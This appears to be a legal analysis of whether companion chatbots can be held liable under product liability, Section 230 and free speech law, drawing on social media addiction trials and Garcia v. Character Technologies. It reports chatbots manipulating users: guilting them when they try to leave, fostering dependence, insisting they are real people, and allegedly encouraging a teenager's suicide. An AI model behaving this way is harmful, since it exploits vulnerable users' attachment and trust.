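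Two more teenagers, aged 16 and 18, were due to go to trial together in late October. Both said they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. TikTok and YouTube settled with them first. Meta settled with the second teenager after jury selection had begun, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap settled on November 2, ending the trial before opening statements, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. The first school district chosen for a test trial has also settled with all the companies.

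The terms of the teenagers' settlements are confidential, so other plaintiffs cannot use them as a benchmark. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes Sarah Gardner, a longtime critic of Snap, who believes Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. She may be right, but a company can also settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more. Meta's refusal to pay R.K.C. suggests that it judges cases one at a time.

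Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Daily Journal that he gives little weight to any of the test cases until appellate courts rule on Section 230 and the First Amendment. This is sensible because a jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case, so another jury could hear the same evidence and reach the opposite conclusion. But a published decision by a California appeal court would bind trial judges throughout the state.

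### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico won at trial with a different legal argument, based largely on what Meta had told the public. On March 24, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, where it had failed to protect young users from child predators. The jury counted 75,000 violations, which works out to $5,000 each. Unlike Kaley, the state did not need to trace one child's illness to one feature, because the penalties were calculated per violation.

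A judge then heard the second part of the case without the jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that harms the health or safety of the community, such as a polluted river. On August 6, the court ordered Meta to pay $567 million for measures to reduce the harm (abatement). The order also limits accounts of users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and requires age verification.

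Two months later, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty. The order followed a jury's finding that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, so it is not evidence about addictive design. Meta has said it will appeal.

The jury's part of the case may be more relevant to chatbot companies. A false claim about safety is the company's own statement, so the state has less need to separate design from other people's content. An operator that advertises its companion as safe for teenagers while its own records show otherwise could face a similar claim, and states have already sued OpenAI.

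### The $18 billion settlement

The settlement between Meta and the other states came eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, California. The states had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed its platforms to drive compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of federal law. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the agreement's details and approved it on August 26, the day the parties submitted it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The agreement is now a consent judgment, which a court can enforce as its own order.

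The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico had its own judgment, and Florida's attorney general refused to join because he considered the terms too weak. He called the payments "peanuts" (The Free Speech Center, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states in trial*, 2026). Meta counts Texas among the participants, but PPC Land found that the signed agreement lists it only as a state that may still join.

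The headline figure is also slightly too high. PPC Land added up the payment schedules and found a maximum of $17.2 billion over ten years, including $459 million for separate privacy complaints. Meta must pay about $12.2 billion regardless. It owes the remaining $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent time limits and the most profitable of them also owe the states comparable sums. The states therefore have a large financial incentive to pursue Meta's rivals, and Meta (2026) has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

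Meta must, by default, limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, silence most notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts, and offer a feed not personalized by an algorithm. If all three rivals adopt equivalent limits, the daily allowance falls to one hour per app, with a two-hour total across Meta's apps, and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

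These limits depend on knowing who is under 18, so the agreement also requires age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. By August 2027, commercial age checks that Meta uses must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The error limits are looser at first for methods Meta develops itself. When Meta suspects a supposed adult is a teenager, it must ask for a further check and treat anyone who declines as a teenager.

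An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents will examine whether the company complies and publish summaries of the findings. The audit may be as useful as the time limits, since until now outsiders have mostly learned how these features work from lawsuits and whistleblowers. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce many of the changes, so nobody yet knows whether they reduce compulsive use.

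Meta denies the allegations and admits no wrongdoing. The agreement leaves individuals and school districts free to sue. By its own terms, it does not set a precedent or a standard of care (a benchmark for what a reasonable company would do) in states that did not join, and lawyers generally cannot use it as evidence in other cases. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company therefore can't cite the two-hour limit as a legal duty. But once Meta applies such limits to millions of teenagers, other companies will find it harder to argue that the limits are impractical.

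The agreement does not cover companion chatbots. Its conditions on rivals can extend to new social media platforms that become popular with teenagers, but they exclude products whose main function is AI chat. The two-hour limit also exempts messaging, perhaps because the parties were less concerned about messages between friends than about an endless feed. A companion chatbot consists almost entirely of messaging, so a limit with the same exemption would barely restrict its use.

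### What carries over to chatbots

Using internal documents as evidence is the tactic from these cases that would transfer best to chatbot lawsuits. Kaley's lawyers used them to argue that the companies knew what they were doing. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company could ask for engagement targets, tests of different personas, or estimates of how many users had become attached. OpenAI's published estimate of emotional attachment suggests that such records exist. Chatbot companies may also have complete transcripts, which could show what the product told a user over several months. Transcripts can also help the defense if they show that the user was suicidal or had lost all their friends before the relationship with the chatbot began.

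Usage records can also help either side. R.K.C.'s case was undermined by his use of only ten minutes a day. Character.AI's chief executive has put average use of his product at 80 minutes. Heavy use would not prove harm, but the company could not then argue that the plaintiff hardly used the product.

The design theory itself applies less directly to companion chatbots. Most of the features at issue in the social media cases have a rough equivalent in these chatbots, but a jury could assess only some of those equivalents without considering what the chatbot wrote.

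| Social media feature | Nearest equivalent in a companion chatbot | Can a jury assess it without the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | A conversation with no natural end | Mostly |
| Notifications | Unsolicited messages from the companion | Timing and frequency, but not emotional appeals |
| Personalized recommendations | Memory of earlier conversations | Partly |
| Autoplay | Replies that delay a goodbye | No |
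| Like counts | Flattery and agreement | No |

This is awkward for plaintiffs because the best experimental evidence, on warm personas and manipulative replies to users who say goodbye, is about what chatbots say. If a judge told jurors to ignore everything the chatbot wrote, they could hardly consider that evidence.

Plaintiffs can reasonably answer that the design is the model's general tendency and the words are evidence of it. Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer or colder by adjusting a single setting inside the model, without writing any of its replies. A company that makes its chatbot clingy through training has made a choice that affects every conversation, much as a company that switches on autoplay has. Plaintiffs may also not need to separate design from content. Social media plaintiffs had to do so because other people wrote the posts, but a chatbot company's own model writes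 the replies. Whether Section 230 protects such text is unsettled.

The comparison is also limited because these cases concerned children. Kaley was an adult by the time of her trial, but her case was about what the platforms had done to her as a child, and her lawyer told the jury that the companies had deliberately targeted children. The limits that New Mexico and the other states obtained protect users under 18, and the settlement relies on parents to decide when to relax them. An isolated 45-year-old who can't stop talking to a companion has no parent overseeing his use, and these cases don't establish that a company must limit it.

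## Can a chatbot be a defective product?

The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google rested on negligence. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the trial court was unwilling to extend product liability law to social media. Under strict product liability, Kaley would not have had to prove that anyone was careless, and people who sue chatbot companies want the same advantage. The companies argue that a chatbot is not a product.

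### Why words are not usually products

American product liability law developed around physical goods. Many states follow section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. The section makes sellers liable for physical harm from unreasonably dangerous products even if they took every possible care. Its examples include cars, tires, chairs and insecticides.

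The best-known case on whether words can be a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The plaintiffs had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and they became critically ill and needed liver transplants. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not. The judges feared that authors would stop sharing ideas if they could owe damages without being at fault. They also refused to make an exception for instructional books, because they saw no clear line between a guide to exercise and a guide to living well.

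The mushroom hunters had a better argument by analogy, because several courts had held that aeronautical charts are products. The judges in their case distinguished charts from books, seeing a chart as a technical tool, like a compass. They suggested that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another such tool. They also noted that a compass can cause injury by malfunctioning and leading its owner over a cliff, as well as by exploding in someone's hand.

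A companion chatbot resembles both the encyclopedia and the compass. Like the encyclopedia, it affects people through what its words mean. But those words come from a system that a company built and can change, not from an author conveying an idea, which makes the chatbot more like the compass. The harder problem is deciding what counts as a failure. A compass that does not point north has failed, but a chatbot that begs a user to stay may be working as its maker intended.

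### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main American ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product comes from a case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after he died. The facts below are her allegations, which a judge must assume are true when deciding whether a case may go forward. The case later settled, so no jury tested them.

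Sewell downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, which asked him to stay faithful to it and not to entertain romantic interest from other women. Some of the conversations were sexual. According to the complaint, he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without the Daenerys character. He quit the junior varsity basketball team and spent more time alone in his room.

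Sewell's parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, screenshots in the lawsuit show the chatbot asking Sewell about suicidal thoughts and then appearing to normalize or encourage them. In February 2024, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the Daenerys character what it would think if he came home to it right away. It urged him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

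Dependence and isolation are central to this account, but Garcia sued over a death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida therefore did not have to decide whether dependence alone would have been enough. In an order signed on May 20, 2025, she allowed all but one of the main claims to proceed.

| Claim | Garcia's main argument | Ruling |
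|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app's design, including its human-like characters, was defective | Proceeds, so far as it concerns defects in the app |
| Negligence | The defendants released the app despite a foreseeable risk | Proceeds |
| Failure to warn | She would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers | Proceeds |
| Negligence per se (carelessness shown by breaking a safety law) | Characters simulated sexual activity with a child under 16 | Proceeds |
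| Deceptive and unfair practices | Characters insisted that they were real people | Proceeds |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants profited from Sewell's subscription and personal data | Proceeds |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The defendants' conduct was outrageous | Dismissed |

The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service. Florida's rules on strict liability do not define "product." Conway found that courts generally agree that ideas, images and words are not products, but disagree about digital platforms. One California judge had considered Facebook more like a service, while another had compared some functions of social media to physical property. A Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by someone struck by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

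Conway concluded that Character.AI is a product to the extent that the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She classed the complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as complaints about content. She classed four others as complaints about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, it lacked ways to report problems, its characters used programmed human mannerisms, and users could not exclude indecent content. She reasoned that the conversations may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects."

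This last step is generous to plaintiffs. Almost anything harmful a chatbot says is possible only because of how the company designed it, so under this reasoning very little could count as content rather than design. The comparison with Lyft is also weaker than it looks, because an app can distract a driver whatever it displays, while Sewell's attachment depended on what the characters told him.

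The ruling's treatment of mannerisms may be its most useful part for future plaintiffs. The complaint described characters that stuttered and used sounds such as "Uhm" to seem human. Although these are words too, Conway treated the decision to program them as design. A general tendency to plead with users who say goodbye looks more like a mannerism than a particular idea, so it may count as design too.

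Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology, that engineers had built the original model at Google, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. Publishing technology that another company later imitated would not have been enough. A Google spokesperson told ABA Journal that the company never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. If other courts adopt this approach, it could matter for companion apps that rely on a larger company's model, although cloud providers usually give ordinary customers much less help than Garcia alleged Google gave Character.AI.

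Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning, but they don't have to. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal this kind of ruling immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by FIRE, a free speech group that opposes the decision. Conway denied permission for an early appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case then settled before a higher court could consider the order.

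### Two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff who establishes that a chatbot is a product still has to prove that it is defective. Courts use two tests for defective design. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility* test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which depends largely on whether the company could have used a reasonable alternative design that was safer.

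States differ over which test to use. Florida's Supreme Court chose consumer expectations in 2015 and does not require plaintiffs to propose an alternative design. California allows either test, but its courts reserve consumer expectations for cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Under California's version of risk-utility, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

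Plaintiffs have already used the first test against a general-purpose chatbot. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California couple allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his life. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that the chatbot did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

### A companion that pleads with the user to stay

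Suppose a user says goodbye and the companion replies that it will be hurt if they leave. De Freitas and colleagues found such replies on popular apps, so this is a realistic feature to test.

Under the consumer expectations test, the result depends largely on whose expectations count. An adult who pays for a romantic companion may expect some clinginess, but a 13-year-old who downloads an app rated for 12 and over probably doesn't expect it to object when they close it. Advertising can also affect what users expect. Character.AI marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive," according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, an account by a group that supports Garcia. A plaintiff could argue that this slogan encourages people to trust the product as they would a friend. The company could reply that it promised a lifelike companion, and that expressing sadness when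 users leave is part of being lifelike.

The plaintiff must also show that the reply is dangerous, not just annoying. Few jurors would consider a single reply unsafe if it delays someone by about a minute. The plaintiff would have to argue that hundreds of such replies over several months can make a vulnerable user unable to stop, and no one has tested that. Publicity could also weaken the claim, because people who hear more about manipulative chatbots may come to expect them. A California judge might also decide that jurors have too little experience with companion chatbots to use this test.

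The risk-utility test looks better for the plaintiff because a chatbot's pleas to stay have so little benefit for users, who showed no sign of enjoying them in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Some users do want an emotional, dramatic character, and a flat goodbye might disappoint them, but a companion could say it enjoyed the conversation without suggesting that the user is wrong to leave. The likelihood of serious harm is unknown, though the harm could be grave for a user who is already suicidal or dependent. Even a modest risk may outweigh such a small benefit.

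The simplest alternative design is a chatbot that answers a goodbye with a goodbye, as the wellness app Flourish already does. An operator could train its model to do this, or run a second program that checks replies to farewells and rejects any that use guilt. The second program would add some cost and delay, but Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that such detection is feasible. Making the chatbot colder overall would be harder to defend as an alternative because it would change the product for everyone.

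National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) doubts that the idea of a feasible alternative design fits language models well. The objection has some merit. A carmaker can replace a faulty part, but a language model has no separate part that produces goodbyes, and retraining it to fix one behavior can change others. The objection is stronger against a demand that a chatbot never say anything harmful than against a demand to fix one kind of reply at a recognizable moment, such as when a user says goodbye.

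An operator might also blame the user who created the character. Garcia alleged that custom characters on Character.AI depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and the company's records could help settle whether that is true. If thousands of unrelated characters plead in the same way, the users who wrote them are unlikely to be the only cause.

The alternative design must also be one that would have prevented the injury. A rule about farewells would not have changed Sewell's last conversation, because he was not trying to end it. Garcia would have needed a different alternative, such as a system that recognizes signs of suicidal intent or an age check that kept 14-year-olds off the app. The farewell rule fits much better for someone who spends months trying and failing to log off. That person's design claim is fairly strong, but it is less certain that the law recognizes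 the injury.

### Would a warning have helped?

A failure-to-warn claim depends partly on what the company knew or should have known. Garcia's complaint alleges that Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by Character.AI's founders, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had worried users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text. Conway accepted that these allegations, if true, could support a finding that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider evidence of what Google had since done to correct the problem. Worrying that users might read too much into a chatbot's text is also very different from knowing that teenagers would become dependent.

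The experiments on warm personas and OpenAI's estimate of user attachment will make it harder for companies that release chatbots now to claim they didn't know the risks. The plaintiffs in a suit over Zane Shamblin's death allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT's human-like design "encouraged substitution for human support," according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

In *Winter*, the judges refused to require a warning because the publisher would have had to check the whole book to know what to warn about. That reasoning doesn't apply well to an operator that tests its own model and may keep complete transcripts.

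A notice that the companion is not human would do little about dependence, because people can know they are talking to software and still be unable to stop. A useful warning would explain that some users find it hard to stop, and that they lose sleep or withdraw from friends. It would also tell users that the companion may express sadness when they leave, and where they can get help. Users would need to see the warning before they became attached, and the companion would have to avoid contradicting it. Garcia alleged that many Character.AI characters, when asked, insisted that they were real people.

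A plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, a claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the existing warnings or already knew the risk. Conway accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app, and did not require her to show that she usually follows warnings. A parent can plausibly argue this because she is not the one attached to the chatbot. An adult user who sues would have to argue that he would have stopped himself. That is believable if the warning came on his first day of use, but much less so after six months of dependence. A design change would help such a user more than a warning because it does not rely on his self-control.

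Warnings can also protect companies. According to ABA Journal, a court rejected a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI partly because the company had told users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Character.AI began notifying teenagers who had spent more than an hour on the platform. Such a notice is useful for keeping track of time, but it doesn't explain why they might find it hard to leave.

### American cases since Garcia

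The largest group of chatbot cases is in San Francisco. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of California Superior Court brought together suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The number of suits grew from 12 to 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

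Most of these cases involve suicide or delusions. One exception is a product liability suit by Paul Hebert, an adult who wrote a book on dependency. His May 2026 complaint alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm over several months, according to Tech Observer. His case may show more about how courts treat psychological harm to an adult than the cases about deaths.

Federal courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product either. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The claims include strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn, according to Courthouse News. Seeborg ruled only that the case could continue alongside similar ones in state court, without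 deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

In October, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The court could offer a second opinion on Conway's reasoning, but the case is less useful for predicting how courts will treat companion chatbots. OpenAI describes the dispute as one about the criminal use of factual information, which makes it more like the mushroom encyclopedia case than one about a character that asks a teenager to be faithful.

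Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending their focus on design from social media to AI, but one early ruling is limited evidence for that. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego County Superior Court judge tentatively allowed a claim that the Uber app is a product simply because the plaintiffs had alleged it and she had to assume it was true. She also noted that written trial court rulings set no precedent. Chatbot plaintiffs can likewise survive early motions without ever getting a firm answer on whether a chatbot is a product.

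The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would let users and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and it would cover emotional distress as well as physical injury. Under the bill, plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and causation. It has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

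### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has decided that software is a product. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law that did not mention software, and it covers AI systems whether they run on a user's phone or a company's servers. It applies to products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026, so no court has applied it yet. An older companion app may come under the new rules if its operator substantially modifies it, for example through a major update.

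The directive leaves some doubt about whether a chatbot's replies can make it a defective product. Its preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice reached a result much like *Winter* under the old law, holding that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its inaccurate advice about grated horseradish had injured a reader. An operator could argue that a chatbot's replies are information too. A user would answer that the complaint is about how the software behaves, as Garcia argued in Florida.

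A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but courts must also consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and the particular needs of the people it is meant for. A companion sold to lonely people would therefore have to be reasonably safe for lonely people. Because the standard is what people are entitled to expect, rather than what they do expect, a company could not excuse manipulation by showing that users have grown used to it.

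The directive also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health." The preamble describes this as harm that affects a person's general health and could require therapy or medical treatment. A user whose doctor attributes their depression to a companion chatbot could qualify. Dependence alone is harder to bring under this definition, because the World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but not chatbot dependence. A user would probably need a diagnosis of a broader addictive disorder, or of another illness that the dependence caused.

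Proof should be easier than under the old rules. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions, perhaps by showing that the user was severely depressed before downloading the chatbot app.

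The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by December 9. If a country misses the deadline, users there generally cannot rely on the directive when suing a private company, and may have to use the older national law in the meantime.

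## Do Section 230 and free speech law protect what a chatbot says?

An American plaintiff who persuades a court that a chatbot is a defective product can still lose if the law protects what the chatbot wrote. An operator might invoke Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's words, or the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. The two defenses are hard to combine because Section 230 requires the company to argue that someone else provided the words, while its free speech argument is strongest if the words are its own.

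### Section 230 and text written by a model

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider." *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes the definition of such a provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same text, so a company that helps write a user's post may lose its protection.

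The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, denies Section 230 protection to a company that contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 it applied this "material contribution" test to Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, using menus it had written. The court held that Section 230 did not protect these questions, which allegedly led to housing discrimination, but did protect a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

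Section 230 does not seem to protect a companion chatbot's replies, because the company's own model generates them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees, saying that a company cannot claim immunity if it contributed to creating the content (quoted in Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*). The law professor Eugene Volokh also thinks the law does not cover AI-generated content, as he discusses in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

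Companies could reply that a model only remixes text that other people wrote. Daily Journal cites Volokh's answer that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has encountered before. The remix argument would also make novelists mere conduits for the books they have read. Some companion apps run on another company's model, and their operators could argue that the model's maker is the "other" provider. That argument is also weak if the operator wrote the companion's persona, because the operator then shares responsibility for the replies.

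### The nearest ruling, and characters that users create

The closest a court has come to deciding the question is *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertisements. Investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tools to produce fraudulent ads for Chinese penny stocks. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The plaintiffs had alleged that Meta took part by "literally generating" the ads' text and images, according to the ruling as reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration" but reasoned that the resulting language "is still the creation of Meta."

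Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit and point out that Seeborg could have relied on material contribution alone. On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because Section 230 protected Meta against the plaintiffs' only complaint, that its algorithms had spread the scammers' ads.

The two rulings help with the harder problem of characters that users create. On Character.AI, a creator supplies a name, a description and a definition, and the model generates what the character says. Suppose someone creates a jealous boyfriend who becomes distraught whenever the user tries to leave. If the app displays this description unchanged, Section 230 probably protects the company, as it protected Roommates.com for what users typed into a blank box. It may also protect a decision to recommend the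 boyfriend to lonely users, since recommending resembles the amplification in *Suddeth*. But the model writes the boyfriend's pleas, and by the reasoning in *Bouck* they are the company's creation even though a user inspired them.

Under the material contribution test, the company could still argue that the creator asked for jealousy, so whatever is harmful in the replies came from the creator. This argument is plausible for a character that follows a detailed script, but much less so if, as Garcia alleged, custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If a character pleads with users when nobody asked it to, the company can't attribute the pleading to another author.

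*Bouck* is an early ruling by one trial judge, and the plaintiffs still lost. Seeborg dismissed their case in June 2026 because a federal statute generally bars large state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy nationally traded securities. The statute applied because the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped to create the false statements. Chatbot plaintiffs face a similar risk with the First Amendment, because insisting that the company wrote the chatbot's words makes it easier for the company to claim them as its own speech.

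### Why the question remains open

As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content (Fortune, 2025). There still seems to be no ruling on a companion chatbot's own replies, partly because companies have avoided asking for one. When a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation, the company could have invoked Section 230, but it relied on ordinary defamation defenses and won. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI did not want to risk a ruling that could deny it both Section 230 and First Amendment protection.

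Google made a similar choice when Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over false statements its AI tools had produced about him. None of its three arguments for dismissal relied on Section 230, and it assumed for the motion that AI output "can be defamatory," as Judge Adams noted in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The case is going ahead. These companies may be saving the defense for a better case, or they may think it would fail.

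Section 230 has also become a less useful defense. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that it is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, object that the statute's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 will now generally have to keep litigating before it can appeal. A chatbot operator could therefore have to hand over internal documents about engagement, the kind of documents that gave the social media plaintiffs much of their best evidence.

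Congress could settle whether Section 230 protects chatbot output. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed immunity for claims involving generative AI, including those involving user-created characters. Neither chamber passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The free speech arguments

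The First Amendment restrains only the government, but since 1964 the Supreme Court has treated a court's award of damages for speech as a government restriction. A company can therefore use the amendment as a defense against a private lawsuit.

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbots' words. Its motion, quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, claimed that liability would violate the rights of "millions of C.AI users." Free Speech Center reports that the developers' lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. The worry is that companies facing large damages would make their chatbots refuse anything risky, including conversations that help people.

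The company could cite many precedents in which courts dismissed suits that blamed a suicide or killing on a song, film or game. ABA Journal, citing Courthouse News, reports that the company compared its case to a 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne. That suit involved a boy who had listened to Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" before he died. A California appeals court rejected the claim in 1988.

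Garcia answered that her claims targeted the design of a product. She also argued, according to the National Constitution Center's account of the dispute, that words are speech only if a human being meant to express something by them. Her lawyers cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a "talking" cat whose owners tried to raise a free speech claim on his behalf. The appeals court held that a cat is not a person and has no rights under the Bill of Rights.

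Goldman observed in his analysis of *Garcia* that basing the defense on users' rights lets the company avoid saying who wrote the words, so it can deny being their publisher if someone sues for defamation. He thinks that chatbot output is plainly speech, but he was uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive words that had allegedly addicted that listener.

His discomfort points to a weakness in this defense when the case is about dependence. If a dependent adult sued, the company would invoke users' rights against one of its own users, who says he wanted to stop listening. It could reply that it is defending the rights of everyone else who enjoys the product. That is a fair answer to a demand to ban affectionate companions, but a weaker one to a single person's claim for damages.

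### The speech ruling in *Garcia*

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that Character Technologies could raise the argument on its users' behalf. A business can sometimes assert its customers' rights, and she compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men.

The company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people talking on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway found these comparisons undeveloped. She wrote that the important question is how a chatbot resembles those media, and that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." She was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage."

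Conway left the question undecided because she was ruling only on whether the case could go forward, before either side had presented evidence about how the chatbots work. The defendants could have raised the argument again with a better explanation, and she could have accepted it, but the case settled first. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) had urged an immediate appeal because early decisions about a new technology can shape later ones, and delay discourages speech. The question may soon reach another judge. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, and in October 2026 a victim's widow argued that it does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

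Conway's reasoning has drawn strong criticism. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the conservative think tank AEI, argues that she was wrong. Goldman considers stringing words together the definition of speech and thinks the real question is who the speaker is. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects such output, mainly because users have rights to listen and to create their own speech. This is consistent with Volokh's view of Section 230, since words can be protected speech without being somebody else's.

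Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating through a chatbot. He reasons that a video game's designers have something to convey, but a system like ChatGPT can produce almost any opinion, including many that its makers have never considered. His argument is more convincing for a general-purpose chatbot than for a companion, because a company that writes a persona, trains it to be affectionate and sells it as a girlfriend has decided much of what the chatbot will convey.

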